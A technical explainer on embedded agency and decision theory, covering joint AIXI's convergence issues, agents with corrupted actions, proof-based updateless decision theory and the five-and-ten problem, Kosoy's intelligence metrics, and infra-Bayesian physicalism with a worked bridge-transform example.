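This can make up for a missed copy. Return to the agent that recognizes the first of P2's calls but not the second. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. Under one, each call independently returns 1 with probability 0.9, and under the other, with probability 0.1. With an outside input, the agent's own answer is no evidence about the second call, so $p$ is 1/2 and the agent is indifferent between its answers. In joint prediction, supposing that it answers 1 raises the first hypothesis to 0.9, so

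$$p = 0.9 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.82$$

and the agent answers 1. It has used a correlation without working out where the correlation comes from. This is evidential reasoning, so the same agent could be misled by a correlation like the one in the smoking lesion problem.

Joint prediction also loses a convergence guarantee. A predictor based on the universal prior converges to correct predictions if some hypothesis in its prior generates the data. Joint AIXI probably does not meet this condition, because none of its hypotheses can perform the computation needed to choose its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

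The test environment returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to the whole series of correct rewards provably falls to zero. Under AIXI's own prior, this probability never drops below a fixed positive number, because one of the programs in that prior copies the action.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves the theorem behind this result, which concerns sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. Some programs in the universal prior halt or loop forever, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 add up to less than 1. The proof makes the missing share as large as possible. For a given number $n$, its procedure starts with an empty string. As long as adding some bit would give a string with probability above $2^{-n}$, the procedure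 adds the opposite bit. Each round uses up more than $2^{-n}$ of the available probability, so the procedure must stop, at a string whose two continuations have a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ each. But the string has a short description, since the procedure needs only $n$, so its own probability is at least about $2^{-2\log_2 n}$. For $n = 100$ and ignoring constants, the string has a probability of about $2^{-13}$, and its continuations together have at most $2^{-99}$. Nearly all of the string's probability therefore comes from programs that print it and then nothing more.

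Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence and write every bit twice. The probability of the repeated bit then repeatedly falls below 1 by at least a fixed margin. If it fell to 0.9 a hundred times, the probability of getting all hundred right would be less than 0.00003. The probability of the wrong bit shrinks towards zero while that of the correct bit stays above a positive constant, so the predictor learns which bit comes next but never becomes sure that there will be a next bit.

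Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes much of this. If the correct percept has a probability of 0.09 and the wrong one 0.01, they become 0.9 and 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever actions are taken, as long as the interaction never ends. It is an open problem whether this also holds in environments with randomness, and how fast the probability converges.

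The negative theorem is less damaging because no program can compute the bad sequence of actions, so a deterministic agent on an ordinary computer would never produce that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter add that joint AIXI may never choose such actions either, so they do not know whether it behaves badly in reasonable environments. Reflective oracles restore the missing guarantee by letting an agent include its own policy among its hypotheses.

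### Corrupted actions

The outside-input model also assumes that the world carries out whatever action the agent chooses. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

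Suppose that cleaning a room is worth 10, but that in 60% of visits radiation makes the robot smash equipment, at a cost of 20. AIXI's formula takes the maximum over every future action, so the robot values a visit at 10. The true average is

$$0.4 \cdot 10 - 0.6 \cdot 20 = -8$$

Experience doesn't correct the error. After a bad visit, the robot's records show that it took the action "smash" and that equipment broke. This is accurate information about what smashing does, and the robot doesn't intend to smash anything next time. The same problem would arise if long calculations overheated the hardware and this led to unintended actions.

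Some ordinary learning algorithms make this mistake too. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained several of them on a grid game with a bottle of whisky in the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the game replaces many of the agent's moves with random ones, which makes the goal harder to reach. Q-learning, which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, learned to drink the whisky. It moves its estimate towards

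$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $R$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The maximum presupposes that the agent will be able to carry out the best next action. Langlois and Everitt prove that if Q-learning keeps trying every action in every state, it converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever altered its actions.

Two other methods learned to avoid the bottle. One was a version of the Sarsa algorithm that replaces the maximum with the value of the next action actually executed. The other was an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their total reward. Q-learning could also learn to avoid it if the designer recorded the agent's intended action and treated the random moves as part of the environment.

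Wyeth's "hardened AIXI" applies a similar remedy. At every step it recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step, and uses those choices as its history in place of the executed actions. Radiation then appears as a feature of the rooms. The robot can learn that choosing "clean" in them often leads to broken equipment, and so learn to avoid them.

An agent that predicts its own later actions doesn't need this addition. It can plan only its next action and forecast the rest from experience, including its misbehaviour in radioactive rooms. But the forecast may be too pessimistic. In Wyeth's example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but isn't certain it would choose to swim once in the water. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, an agent that thinks it would swim with probability 0.4 stays, so it never finds out that it would have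 swum. Planning all its actions in advance would solve this problem but bring back the first problem. Wyeth's post includes a proof that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken.

### Letting the world compute the agent

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove the boundary between agent and world altogether. They do this in two stages. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then rewrite both, while an outside device still runs the code. They then let the environment run the code too, so that the agent has only as much time and memory as its surroundings provide. The best agent is

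$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$
$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, and $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at step $t$. The distribution $\rho$ describes how the world is likely to develop, $u$ assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and the factors $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The set $\Pi^{\tilde{l}}$ contains the programs of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits, where $\tilde{l}$ is the length of the longest program the programmers are willing to write. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long.

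AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every step, but Orseau and Ring's takes only one, over the program that the designer installs, and then sums over what the world might do. They therefore write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, make genuine choices.

An agent in the Game of Life illustrates the formula. The designer fills a square of cells with a starting pattern, part of which is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders from outside the square may destroy the heart, so the best starting pattern detects gliders and avoids or deflects them. Such an agent cannot make AIXI's mistake about radioactive rooms, because the formula scores a program by what happens to it, including any damage.

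The same procedure gives the right answer in the three-program example. If all the calls run whatever program the designer installs, "always 1" scores higher than "always 0". The agent doesn't have to search for its copies, because the designer's calculation already includes them. This approach also lets Orseau and Ring avoid the puzzle of an agent that reasons about itself, since the best program may or may not do so. But the proposal doesn't specify how the program should work, and to evaluate the formula, the designer would have to know $\rho$, which Orseau and Ring admit we understand poorly. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the proposal is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

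### Signs of each failure

A designer can look for these failures in small test worlds where the right answer is known.

| Failure | What to check | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed copy | Change the agent's assumption about the other calls in a program like P2 | The forecast reward changes, but the answer stays at 0 |
| Doubt that outputs matter | Compare the values the agent gives to its actions | The differences are tiny, and their order changes with irrelevant details of the prior |
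| Missing probability in joint prediction | Add up the probabilities of all possible next percepts before rescaling | The total repeatedly falls well below 1 |
| Corrupted actions | Log intended and executed actions separately | They differ mostly in certain places, and the agent keeps returning to them |
| Too little trust in itself | Fix the agent's later actions in advance | The agent now takes a first step that it used to refuse |

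The first test can miss an agent that has found some of its copies, since changing that agent's assumption may change its answer. Comparing forecasts with results isn't enough either, because the pessimistic agent expected 0.5 and got 0.5. In a world this small, the designer can instead calculate the reward of every policy and compare the best policy with the one the agent chose.

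## Finding copies of the agent by logical proof

To choose well in a program like P2, an agent has to recognize that both calls compute its own answer. The simplest test is to compare their source code with the agent's, but this fails if someone rewrites the code. Proposed UDT agents instead use logical proof, or assign probabilities to statements they have not yet proved. But an agent that can prove what it will do can also prove nonsense about its other options.

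### Matching source code

Game theorists have studied source matching in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

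Programs that can read each other's code can avoid mutual defection. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so two CliqueBots cooperate. Andrew Critch shows in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one program makes the other defect even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, adds that CliqueBot also defects against an equivalent program written in another language.

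In the three-program example, renaming a variable in one of P2's calls would hide that call from an agent that matches text. The agent would then have to guess what the call returns, and a pessimistic guess would lead it to answer 0.

A designer could strip out comments and standardize variable names before comparing programs, but no such method can catch every copy. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. This applies to copies because an algorithm that could always decide whether a program behaves like the agent could also be used to decide whether any program $h$ halts. It would be applied to a new program that runs $h$, ignores the result and then runs the agent. This new program is a copy of the agent if $h$ halts, and never answers if $h$ runs forever. Alan Turing proved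 in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

The theorem still allows a method that recognizes many copies and misses some. The agent can't safely test a suspected copy, P2, by running it, because P2 would run the agent, which would run P2 again. Because of this kind of infinite recursion, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on programs that search for proofs.

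### Recognizing behaviour by proof

A proof can establish what a program does regardless of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses this to get programs with different code to cooperate. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe programs.

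Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA proves "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true", then PA proves $\varphi$ itself. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If $\varphi$ is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so $\varphi$ is true. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves $\varphi$, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

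FairBot may search forever if there is no proof. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to $k$ symbols, and two copies of it cooperate once $k$ is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized such bounded programs in the proof checker Lean 4. How large $k$ has to be determines how much computation the method would need on a real computer, and Levine lists this as an open problem.

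### Proof-based UDT

FairBot asks a single question about its opponent, whereas a UDT agent has to compare policies. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that does this with proofs alone:

1. The designer supplies a description of the environment, $E()$, which computes an outcome, and of the agent's algorithm, $A()$, which computes a policy. The designer also lists the possible policies, and the possible outcomes from best to worst. Both lists are finite.
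2. Starting with the best outcome $o$, the algorithm takes each policy $\pi$ in turn and asks whether PA proves $A() = \pi \rightarrow E() = o$, meaning "if the agent's algorithm returns $\pi$, the outcome is $o$".
3. It returns the first policy for which such a proof exists. If no policy has one, it moves on to the next-best outcome.
4. If it reaches the end of the list without a proof, it returns the first policy in alphabetical order.

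The agent can apply this algorithm to itself, because a program can contain a complete description of its own code.

In the three-program example, $E()$ computes the weighted total. P1 yields 0 or 1, P2 yields 0 or 4 and P3 yields 2, so the conceivable totals are 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. Suppose someone has rewritten P2's second call in another programming language, as a function `B()`.

The search begins at 1.00. If PA proved that one of the policies leads to 1.00, the algorithm would return that policy. PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so the total would then be 1.00. Neither policy reaches that total, so no such proof exists. At 0.75, the same argument rules out a proof for "always 0", but PA does have a proof for "always 1". If $A()$ returns 1, P1 gives nothing and the first call in P2 returns 1. `B()` does the same calculation as `A()`, so PA can prove that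 the two are equal, and `B()` returns 1 as well. P2 therefore gives 4, which brings the total to 0.75. Because PA can prove this, the algorithm returns "always 1".

The proof locates the copy in the step stating that `B()` equals `A()`, and the algorithm never makes a list of copies. Soares and Fallenstein also consider a version of UDT that reasons from a diagram of causal and logical connections, with one node for the agent's algorithm. That version needs a list of copies before it can start, and nobody has a general method for producing one from a detailed physical description of the world.

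The search also handles copies inside predictors. In another example from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has the agent's source code and a virus that would cost the agent \$150 million unless it pays \$100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only if it concludes from the code that the agent would pay. The possible outcomes, in millions, are 0, −100 and −150. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, because the blackmailer targets agents that pay. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the copy that the blackmailer studies would refuse too, so the algorithm refuses.

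To carry out step 2 in full, the agent needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reveals whether any given program halts. The agent uses it to determine whether a search for a particular proof would ever succeed. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want to define the best policy, not to supply a runnable program.

Averaging over all programs causes a further problem, because the average can take infinitely many values and PA may not prove the exact value for any policy. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent that instead spends a limited time looking for lower bounds of the form "if the agent takes action $a$, the utility is at least $u$". If the proof system is sound, any bound the agent proves for the action it takes will hold. But the agent may have analysed one action more thoroughly than another. If it has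 analysed P1 and P3 for answer 0 but only P2 for answer 1, both lower bounds are 0.5. The agent then misses the advantage of answering 1, because it has counted P3, which should make no difference, only for answer 0.

### The five-and-ten problem

In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. An agent that proves it won't take some action can therefore prove that the action would lead to any outcome.

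Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10 and tries to get as much money as possible. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "taking the \$5 yields $x$, and taking the \$10 yields $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the \$5. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0".

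1. Suppose that PA proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.
2. It gets \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true. It doesn't take the \$10, so the second half is true as well, because its assumption is false.
3. $P$ is therefore true if it is provable, and PA can carry out this argument.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$.

Everything the agent has proved is true, so neither further thought nor experience corrects it. The three-program example has the same flaw if an agent answers 0 whenever it proves that answering 0 earns more, and otherwise answers 1. The same argument works with "answering 0 earns 0.5, and answering 1 earns 0" in place of $P$. The agent answers 0 and receives the 0.5 it predicted.

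Proofs like this are called spurious. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives its proofs from a separate program. The agent checks each proof and acts only on valid ones. The other program searches all possible proofs until it finds one that taking the \$5 is best, and Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find one. A designer therefore can't make an agent safe just by ensuring that its proofs are valid.

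### Repairs and what they cost

Searching through short proofs first works in the simple case, where a short proof shows that taking \$10 yields \$10, but it can fail if the environment performs a long calculation before it pays out the \$10. The natural proof must then cover the calculation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof doesn't need to, so the agent may find it first. cousin_it warns that a designer could cause this by accident, for example by having the agent look first at actions that tend to have shorter proofs.

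Controlling which outcomes the agent considers first is more reliable. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that have a halting oracle and a list of possible utilities for each action. The agent goes down each list, stores the first utility for which it finds a proof, and takes the action with the highest stored value.

Suppose such an agent faces the three-program example and tries 0.50 first for answer 0 and 0.25 first for answer 1. If PA proved that the agent won't answer 1, it would also prove that answering 1 earns 0.25. The agent would then store 0.50 for answer 0 and 0.25 for answer 1, so it would not answer 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent won't answer 1, and the agent answers 0.

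Suppose the agent tries 1.00 first for both answers. A proof that it won't give some answer would lead it to store 1.00 for that answer. It would then choose an answer with a stored value of 1.00, and since PA is sound, it would earn 1.00. Neither answer earns that much, so no such proof exists. The agent therefore stores the correct values and answers 1. Benson-Tilsen proves that for agents of this kind, trying the best possible outcome first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result.

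Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm also starts with the best outcome, so it is safe when the agent applies it to itself. It can fail when a designer uses it to evaluate a different program whose policy is easy to predict. Suppose that the policies High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and that the program always returns Low. PA proves that the program never returns Medium, and therefore that if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3, so the algorithm may recommend Medium.

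Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses an explicit safeguard that Nesov devised. Before the agent compares any actions, it checks whether PA proves that it won't take one of them. If so, it takes that action immediately. This is known as playing chicken with the universe. Suppose PA proved both the true value of answering 1, which is 0.75, and a false value such as 0. PA would then also prove that the agent doesn't answer 1, so the rule would make the agent answer 1, and what PA proved would be false. Since PA is sound, it proves only the true value.

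The rule requires a halting oracle, and Slepnev's agent gives up if PA proves no value for some action. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself, and that it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities, since taking any action that has probability zero might raise that probability only to an infinitesimal amount.

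Some versions of proof-based UDT use provability logic, a modal logic whose symbol $\Box$ stands for "PA proves that". The agent collects every provable statement of the form "this action leads to this outcome", and takes the action paired with the best outcome. It doesn't need a chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then act on a proof of the best outcome and, because PA is sound, would obtain it. Spurious proofs can therefore exist only where they are harmless. A mechanical calculation gives the agent's behaviour without an oracle. This version allows only finitely many actions and outcomes, so it suits the three-program example but not an average over all programs.

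Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, points out that the problem affects only agents that compare actions. A less ambitious agent, which acts once it has proved "if I take this action, I achieve my goal", avoids the problem because it then takes that action, which makes the assumption true. In the three-program example, an agent whose goal is a total of at least 0.7 would answer 1. But the designer has to choose the target well. Either answer would meet a target of 0.4, and the agent would never find a proof for a target of 0.8. If the agent instead looks for any action that beats a default option, it is comparing actions again and the problem returns.

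### Replacing proof with probability

All of these agents need proofs of definite results. Such proofs may not exist if the environment is random, or if other agents in it are trying to prove what the agent will do. An agent could instead assign a probability to each statement it has not yet proved or refuted. One method, logical induction, treats statements as stocks that pay out if true and uses their prices as probabilities. It sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits.

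The five-and-ten problem remains after this change. Scott Garrabrant, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), imagines a trader who owns most of the money in the market and bets that taking the \$10 would turn out badly. The bet is void unless the agent takes the \$10. The agent believes the price and takes the \$5, so the trader never loses anything and can repeat the bet forever. A commenter on the post noted that this example no longer works if the prices are consistent with basic logic and give probability 1 to everything already proved, but added that such proofs are unavailable in the harder problems that people want logical induction for.

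Garrabrant considers making the agent take each action at random with a small probability, so that some bets on every action pay out. Even rare random actions can be disastrous in some settings. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from them when other programs predict its behavior, because a predictor can't foresee a random action. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A guard who steals on a random impulse might go unpunished, but the interviewer won't hire an applicant whose policy is to steal.

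Random actions also bring back the problem of locating copies. Suppose the agent usually answers 0 but occasionally answers 1 at random in each of P2's two calls. If the calls use separate random numbers, then when one answer is a random 1, the other is nearly always 0, and P2 gives no reward. The agent would learn that answering 1 is useless. If both calls use the same random number, both answers switch to 1 together and P2 gives a reward of 4. But as cousin_it observes, a designer who links the random numbers this way is in effect telling the agent where its copies are.

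### Kosoy's updateless intelligence metrics

Kosoy used probabilities for logical statements to score any program that a designer might load into an agent. Her first metric appeared in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014). It starts by treating the truth of every statement as a fair coin toss. At "depth of analysis" $D$, it keeps only those assignments of true and false that contain no contradiction with a proof of length $D$ or less:

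$$P_D(s) = P_0(s \mid \text{no contradictions of length} \le D)$$

Here $P_0(s)$ is 1/2 for every statement $s$. The metric evaluates an action by assuming that the agent takes it, using the greatest depth at which this assumption still has a probability above zero, just before logic would rule the action out. This gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem, because a short proof shows what each choice would pay, but showing which choice the agent makes takes a much longer one.

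The metric also requires an innate model $N$, which describes the agent's hardware and perhaps some of its surroundings. Each hypothesis $H$ about the universe has the weight

$$2^{-L(H)} \left(1 - e^{-t(H)/t}\right)$$

where $L(H)$ is its length in bits, $t(H)$ is how long the universe it describes conforms to $N$, and $t$ is a constant that the designer chooses. If $t$ is 100 steps, a universe that departs from $N$ after one step keeps only about 1% of its normal weight, while one that conforms for 1,000 steps keeps almost all of it. A universe without the agent may get no weight at all, even if a predictor there bases its actions on what the agent would do.

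Kosoy replaced this metric in March 2014 with one that separates the agent's code from the universe it cares about. The score of a program $q$ is

$$I_U(q) = \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y(D)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,]\,\big] \;\Big|\; N\Big]$$

The formula contains two universes, each an infinite sequence of numbers. $X$ is an ideal universe, in which the agent's hardware always works as $N$ describes. $Y$ is the physical universe, in which hardware can break and the agent might not exist. The three averages, from the outside in, work as follows:

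- $\mathbb{E}_T$ averages over programs $T$ that generate the ideal universe, weighted by the universal prior and restricted to those that conform to $N$. The function $Q$ reads the agent's code from this universe, for example from the computer's memory at the start.
- $\mathbb{E}_D$ averages over programs $D$ that generate the physical universe. It uses the universal prior without any conditions, which makes the metric updateless. $D$ here is a program, not the depth of analysis in the first metric.
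- $\mathbb{E}_L$ estimates the utility $U$ of the physical universe, a number between 0 and 1, on the assumption that the code in the ideal universe is $q$.

The universes are linked only by proofs, not by any signal. These are proofs of statements such as "if the code in $X(T)$ is $q$, then the $k$-th binary digit of $U(Y(D))$ is 1". To estimate a digit, Kosoy imagines generating a proof by coin flips. The estimate is the probability that the result proves the digit to be 1, given that it proves the digit to be either 1 or 0. The expected utility is the sum of the estimates for all digits, each multiplied by $2^{-k}$.

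In the three-program example, the rewards must be divided by 4 to fit between 0 and 1. If the natural proofs dominate, "always 0" scores 0.125 and "always 1" scores 0.1875, so the ranking is the same as before. A copy in P2 counts because a proof connects its output to the code in the ideal universe, even if the two run on different hardware.

The new metric removes several problems of the old one. The designer no longer has to choose $t$. Universes without the agent have their full weight, so the agent can account for predictors there. The old metric also implied that an agent should stop trusting its own mind if it discovered even a small early departure from $N$. For example, if $N$ described a human brain down to its elementary particles, the agent might find that it was a simulation accurate only down to molecules. Under the new metric, $N$ restricts only the ideal universe, so this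 discovery gives the agent no reason to stop trusting its mind.

In exchange, the designer has to define utility for every possible universe, which Kosoy's construction with gliders was meant to do. She also acknowledged that an agent's trust in its own reasoning would need a better model of logical uncertainty.

The random proofs do not fully solve the five-and-ten problem either. If the code in $X(T)$ is not $q$, PA can prove this and then prove that any digit is both 0 and 1. Each extra bit halves a proof's probability, so the estimate depends on which proofs are shorter. If a natural proof that a digit is 1 takes 100 bits and a spurious proof that it is 0 takes 110, the estimate based on these two is 1,024/1,025, or 1/1,025 if the lengths are reversed. Kosoy's later physicalist theory no longer relies on such proofs and instead considers which computations a universe runs.

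### Near-copies

A program can be an exact copy of the agent even though Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove it. *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (Case and Ralston, 2016) shows that for any powerful true theory whose axioms a computer can list, some programs are easy to recognize as correct but impossible to prove correct in that theory. For example, a program could return the opposite of the agent's answer if its input encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, and the agent's answer otherwise. No input encodes such a proof, so the program always agrees with the agent. But to prove this for all inputs, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA can still prove that the two agree on any particular input, so the unprovability wouldn't affect an agent that needs only a few observations.

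The agent often needs less than full equivalence. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Proof-based UDT relies on the same kind of implication. The second call in P2 could be to a very different program, as long as PA proves that this program returns 1 if the agent does.

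Some near-copies agree with the agent only part of the time. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs, cooperating has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If the opponent matched the agent less than 75% of the time, the agent should defect.

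A proof can handle the mismatch if the program's code specifies how it arises. Suppose P2 uses a random number to flip its second answer in 20% of runs, and $E()$ computes the average total. Answering 1 is then worth 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, which is still more than 0.5, and PA can prove both values.

Most near-copies have no such line in their code. Another agent might have been trained in a similar way, or might act on a rough idea of how the agent thinks. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The human knows only that UDT agents are good predictors, so she writes 9 and expects the agent to adapt. The agent simulates her, proves that she writes 9, and writes 1. In its proof, the agent treats her choice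 as a fixed fact, even though that choice depends on her crude but correct understanding of the agent.

Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as entirely under its control, with control falling off sharply as the correlation weakens, but they know of no rule for how fast. Duclaux and colleagues use game theory to study partial knowledge. In their model, a program receives a probability distribution over its opponent's possible code instead of the code itself. They also cite earlier games in which each program receives only a score for how similar the two are. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that had more information about each other could sustain more cooperation, and simulated evolution led to more of it. The model takes the information about similarity as given, but a UDT agent facing an unfamiliar program would have to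 work it out from the code.

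## Finding copies by asking which computations a universe runs

Proof search works on code, but a physical agent may know little about the code around it. It can instead ask whether the physical world would look different if its own algorithm returned something else. In 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory based on this question. Kosoy explained it to Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

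The theory responds to a weakness of agents that predict their own observations, as AIXI does. Physics describes particles and fields, not what a particular camera will show, so such an agent has to add bridge rules that translate particles into pixels. These rules are long, and they allow some absurd hypotheses to be stated briefly. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. The exception "when every pixel is black, a constant of nature changes" adds only a few bits to the agent's hypothesis, because "every pixel is black" is a simple statement about observations. The same exception would need a very long description in terms of particles, where nothing distinguishes this camera from other matter. A physicalist agent therefore describes the universe without mentioning itself, and then looks for itself in that description.

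### Hypotheses that leave some things open

The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced infra-Bayesianism as a change to Bayesian decision theory for situations where the true environment is not one the agent can consider, or where the environment can simulate what the agent will do.

Kosoy and Filan discuss a Bayesian agent that sees one bit a day. On even days the bits follow a pattern that one of its hypotheses describes correctly. On odd days it has no idea what to expect, but it must have a single probability distribution, so it assumes fair coin flips. If only a third of the odd-day bits are 1, none of its hypotheses is right about them, and this can also stop the agent from learning the even-day pattern.

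An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. Suppose the agent knows only that the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 10 for a 1 has an expected value of at least 3, and a bet that pays 10 for a 0 has an expected value of at least 4. The agent prefers a certain payment of 5 to either bet. If it averaged over the set, it would value the second bet at 5.5 and take it. The averaging agent has no guarantee if the true probability differs from its average, but the infra-Bayesian agent can expect at least its worst-case value as long as the true distribution is in the set. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases like this, where the agent assigns no single probability.

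A physicalist hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs. The first member of each pair assigns a result to every program the agent considers. Most such assignments are false, but the agent can't tell in advance which is correct. Programs that never halt get a made-up result, which is harmless because nothing that happens could contradict it. The second member is a physical state, meaning the whole history of a universe. Different hypotheses can describe these states in different terms, so one might describe atoms and another the cells of a grid.

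The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1 here. If a set contains a distribution, it also contains every distribution that gives no outcome a higher probability. The agent can then delete possibilities without rescaling the rest.

### The bridge transform, worked by hand

Kosoy's criterion is that a universe runs a computation if the physical world would look different had the result been different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a post about a later version of the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If the physical world would be the same whether the answer were 16 or 42, nobody has entered the multiplication into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

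The bridge transform makes the criterion precise. It takes a hypothesis $\Theta$ about pairs $(y, x)$, where $y$ is the result of the computation and $x$ is the physical state, and returns a set of distributions over triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, where $\alpha$ is the set of results that the physical world does not rule out. The universe has run the computation if $\alpha$ contains only one result, and has not run it if $\alpha$ contains all of them.

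A distribution $\omega$ over triples belongs to the transform if it meets two conditions. It may give weight to a triple only if $y$ is in $\alpha$, since the physical world can't exclude the true result. And for every function $s$ that replaces results with results, the distribution

$$\omega_s(y', x) = \sum_{\alpha \ni y'} \;\sum_{y:\, s(y) = y'} \omega(y, \alpha, x)$$

must belong to $\Theta$. In words, change the results in any way you like, delete the triples whose new result lies outside $\alpha$, and ignore $\alpha$ in what remains. The original hypothesis must still allow the outcome.

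In this example, one program returns 0 or 1, and the universe has two states, lamp off and lamp on. In the first case, the lamp shows the program's result, so the hypothesis allows only the pairs (0, off) and (1, on). In the second case, the lamp is on whatever the result, so the hypothesis allows only (0, on) and (1, on). The table shows the test of two triples in each case, with the result changed from 1 to 0.

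| Lamp | Triple | After changing the result to 0 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the result | (1, {0, 1}, on) | (0, on), which the hypothesis excludes | No |
| Shows the result | (1, {1}, on) | Nothing, since 0 is not in {1} | Yes |
| Always on | (1, {0, 1}, on) | (0, on), which the hypothesis allows | Yes |
| Always on | (1, {1}, on) | Nothing, since 0 is not in {1} | Yes |

With the first lamp, the universe must have run the program. With the second, it may or may not have.

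A less reliable lamp gives an intermediate probability. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the result is 1 and 0.3 if the result is 0. The probability assigned to "not run" must be compatible with both results, so it can include at most 0.3 for the lamp being on and 0.1 for its being off. The universe therefore runs the program with probability at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In general, this minimum equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, the share of their probability that does not overlap.

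### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose the program returns 1 and the lamp is always on. The result and the lamp agree every time, but the lamp would be on even if the result were 0, so their agreement is no evidence that the universe runs the program.

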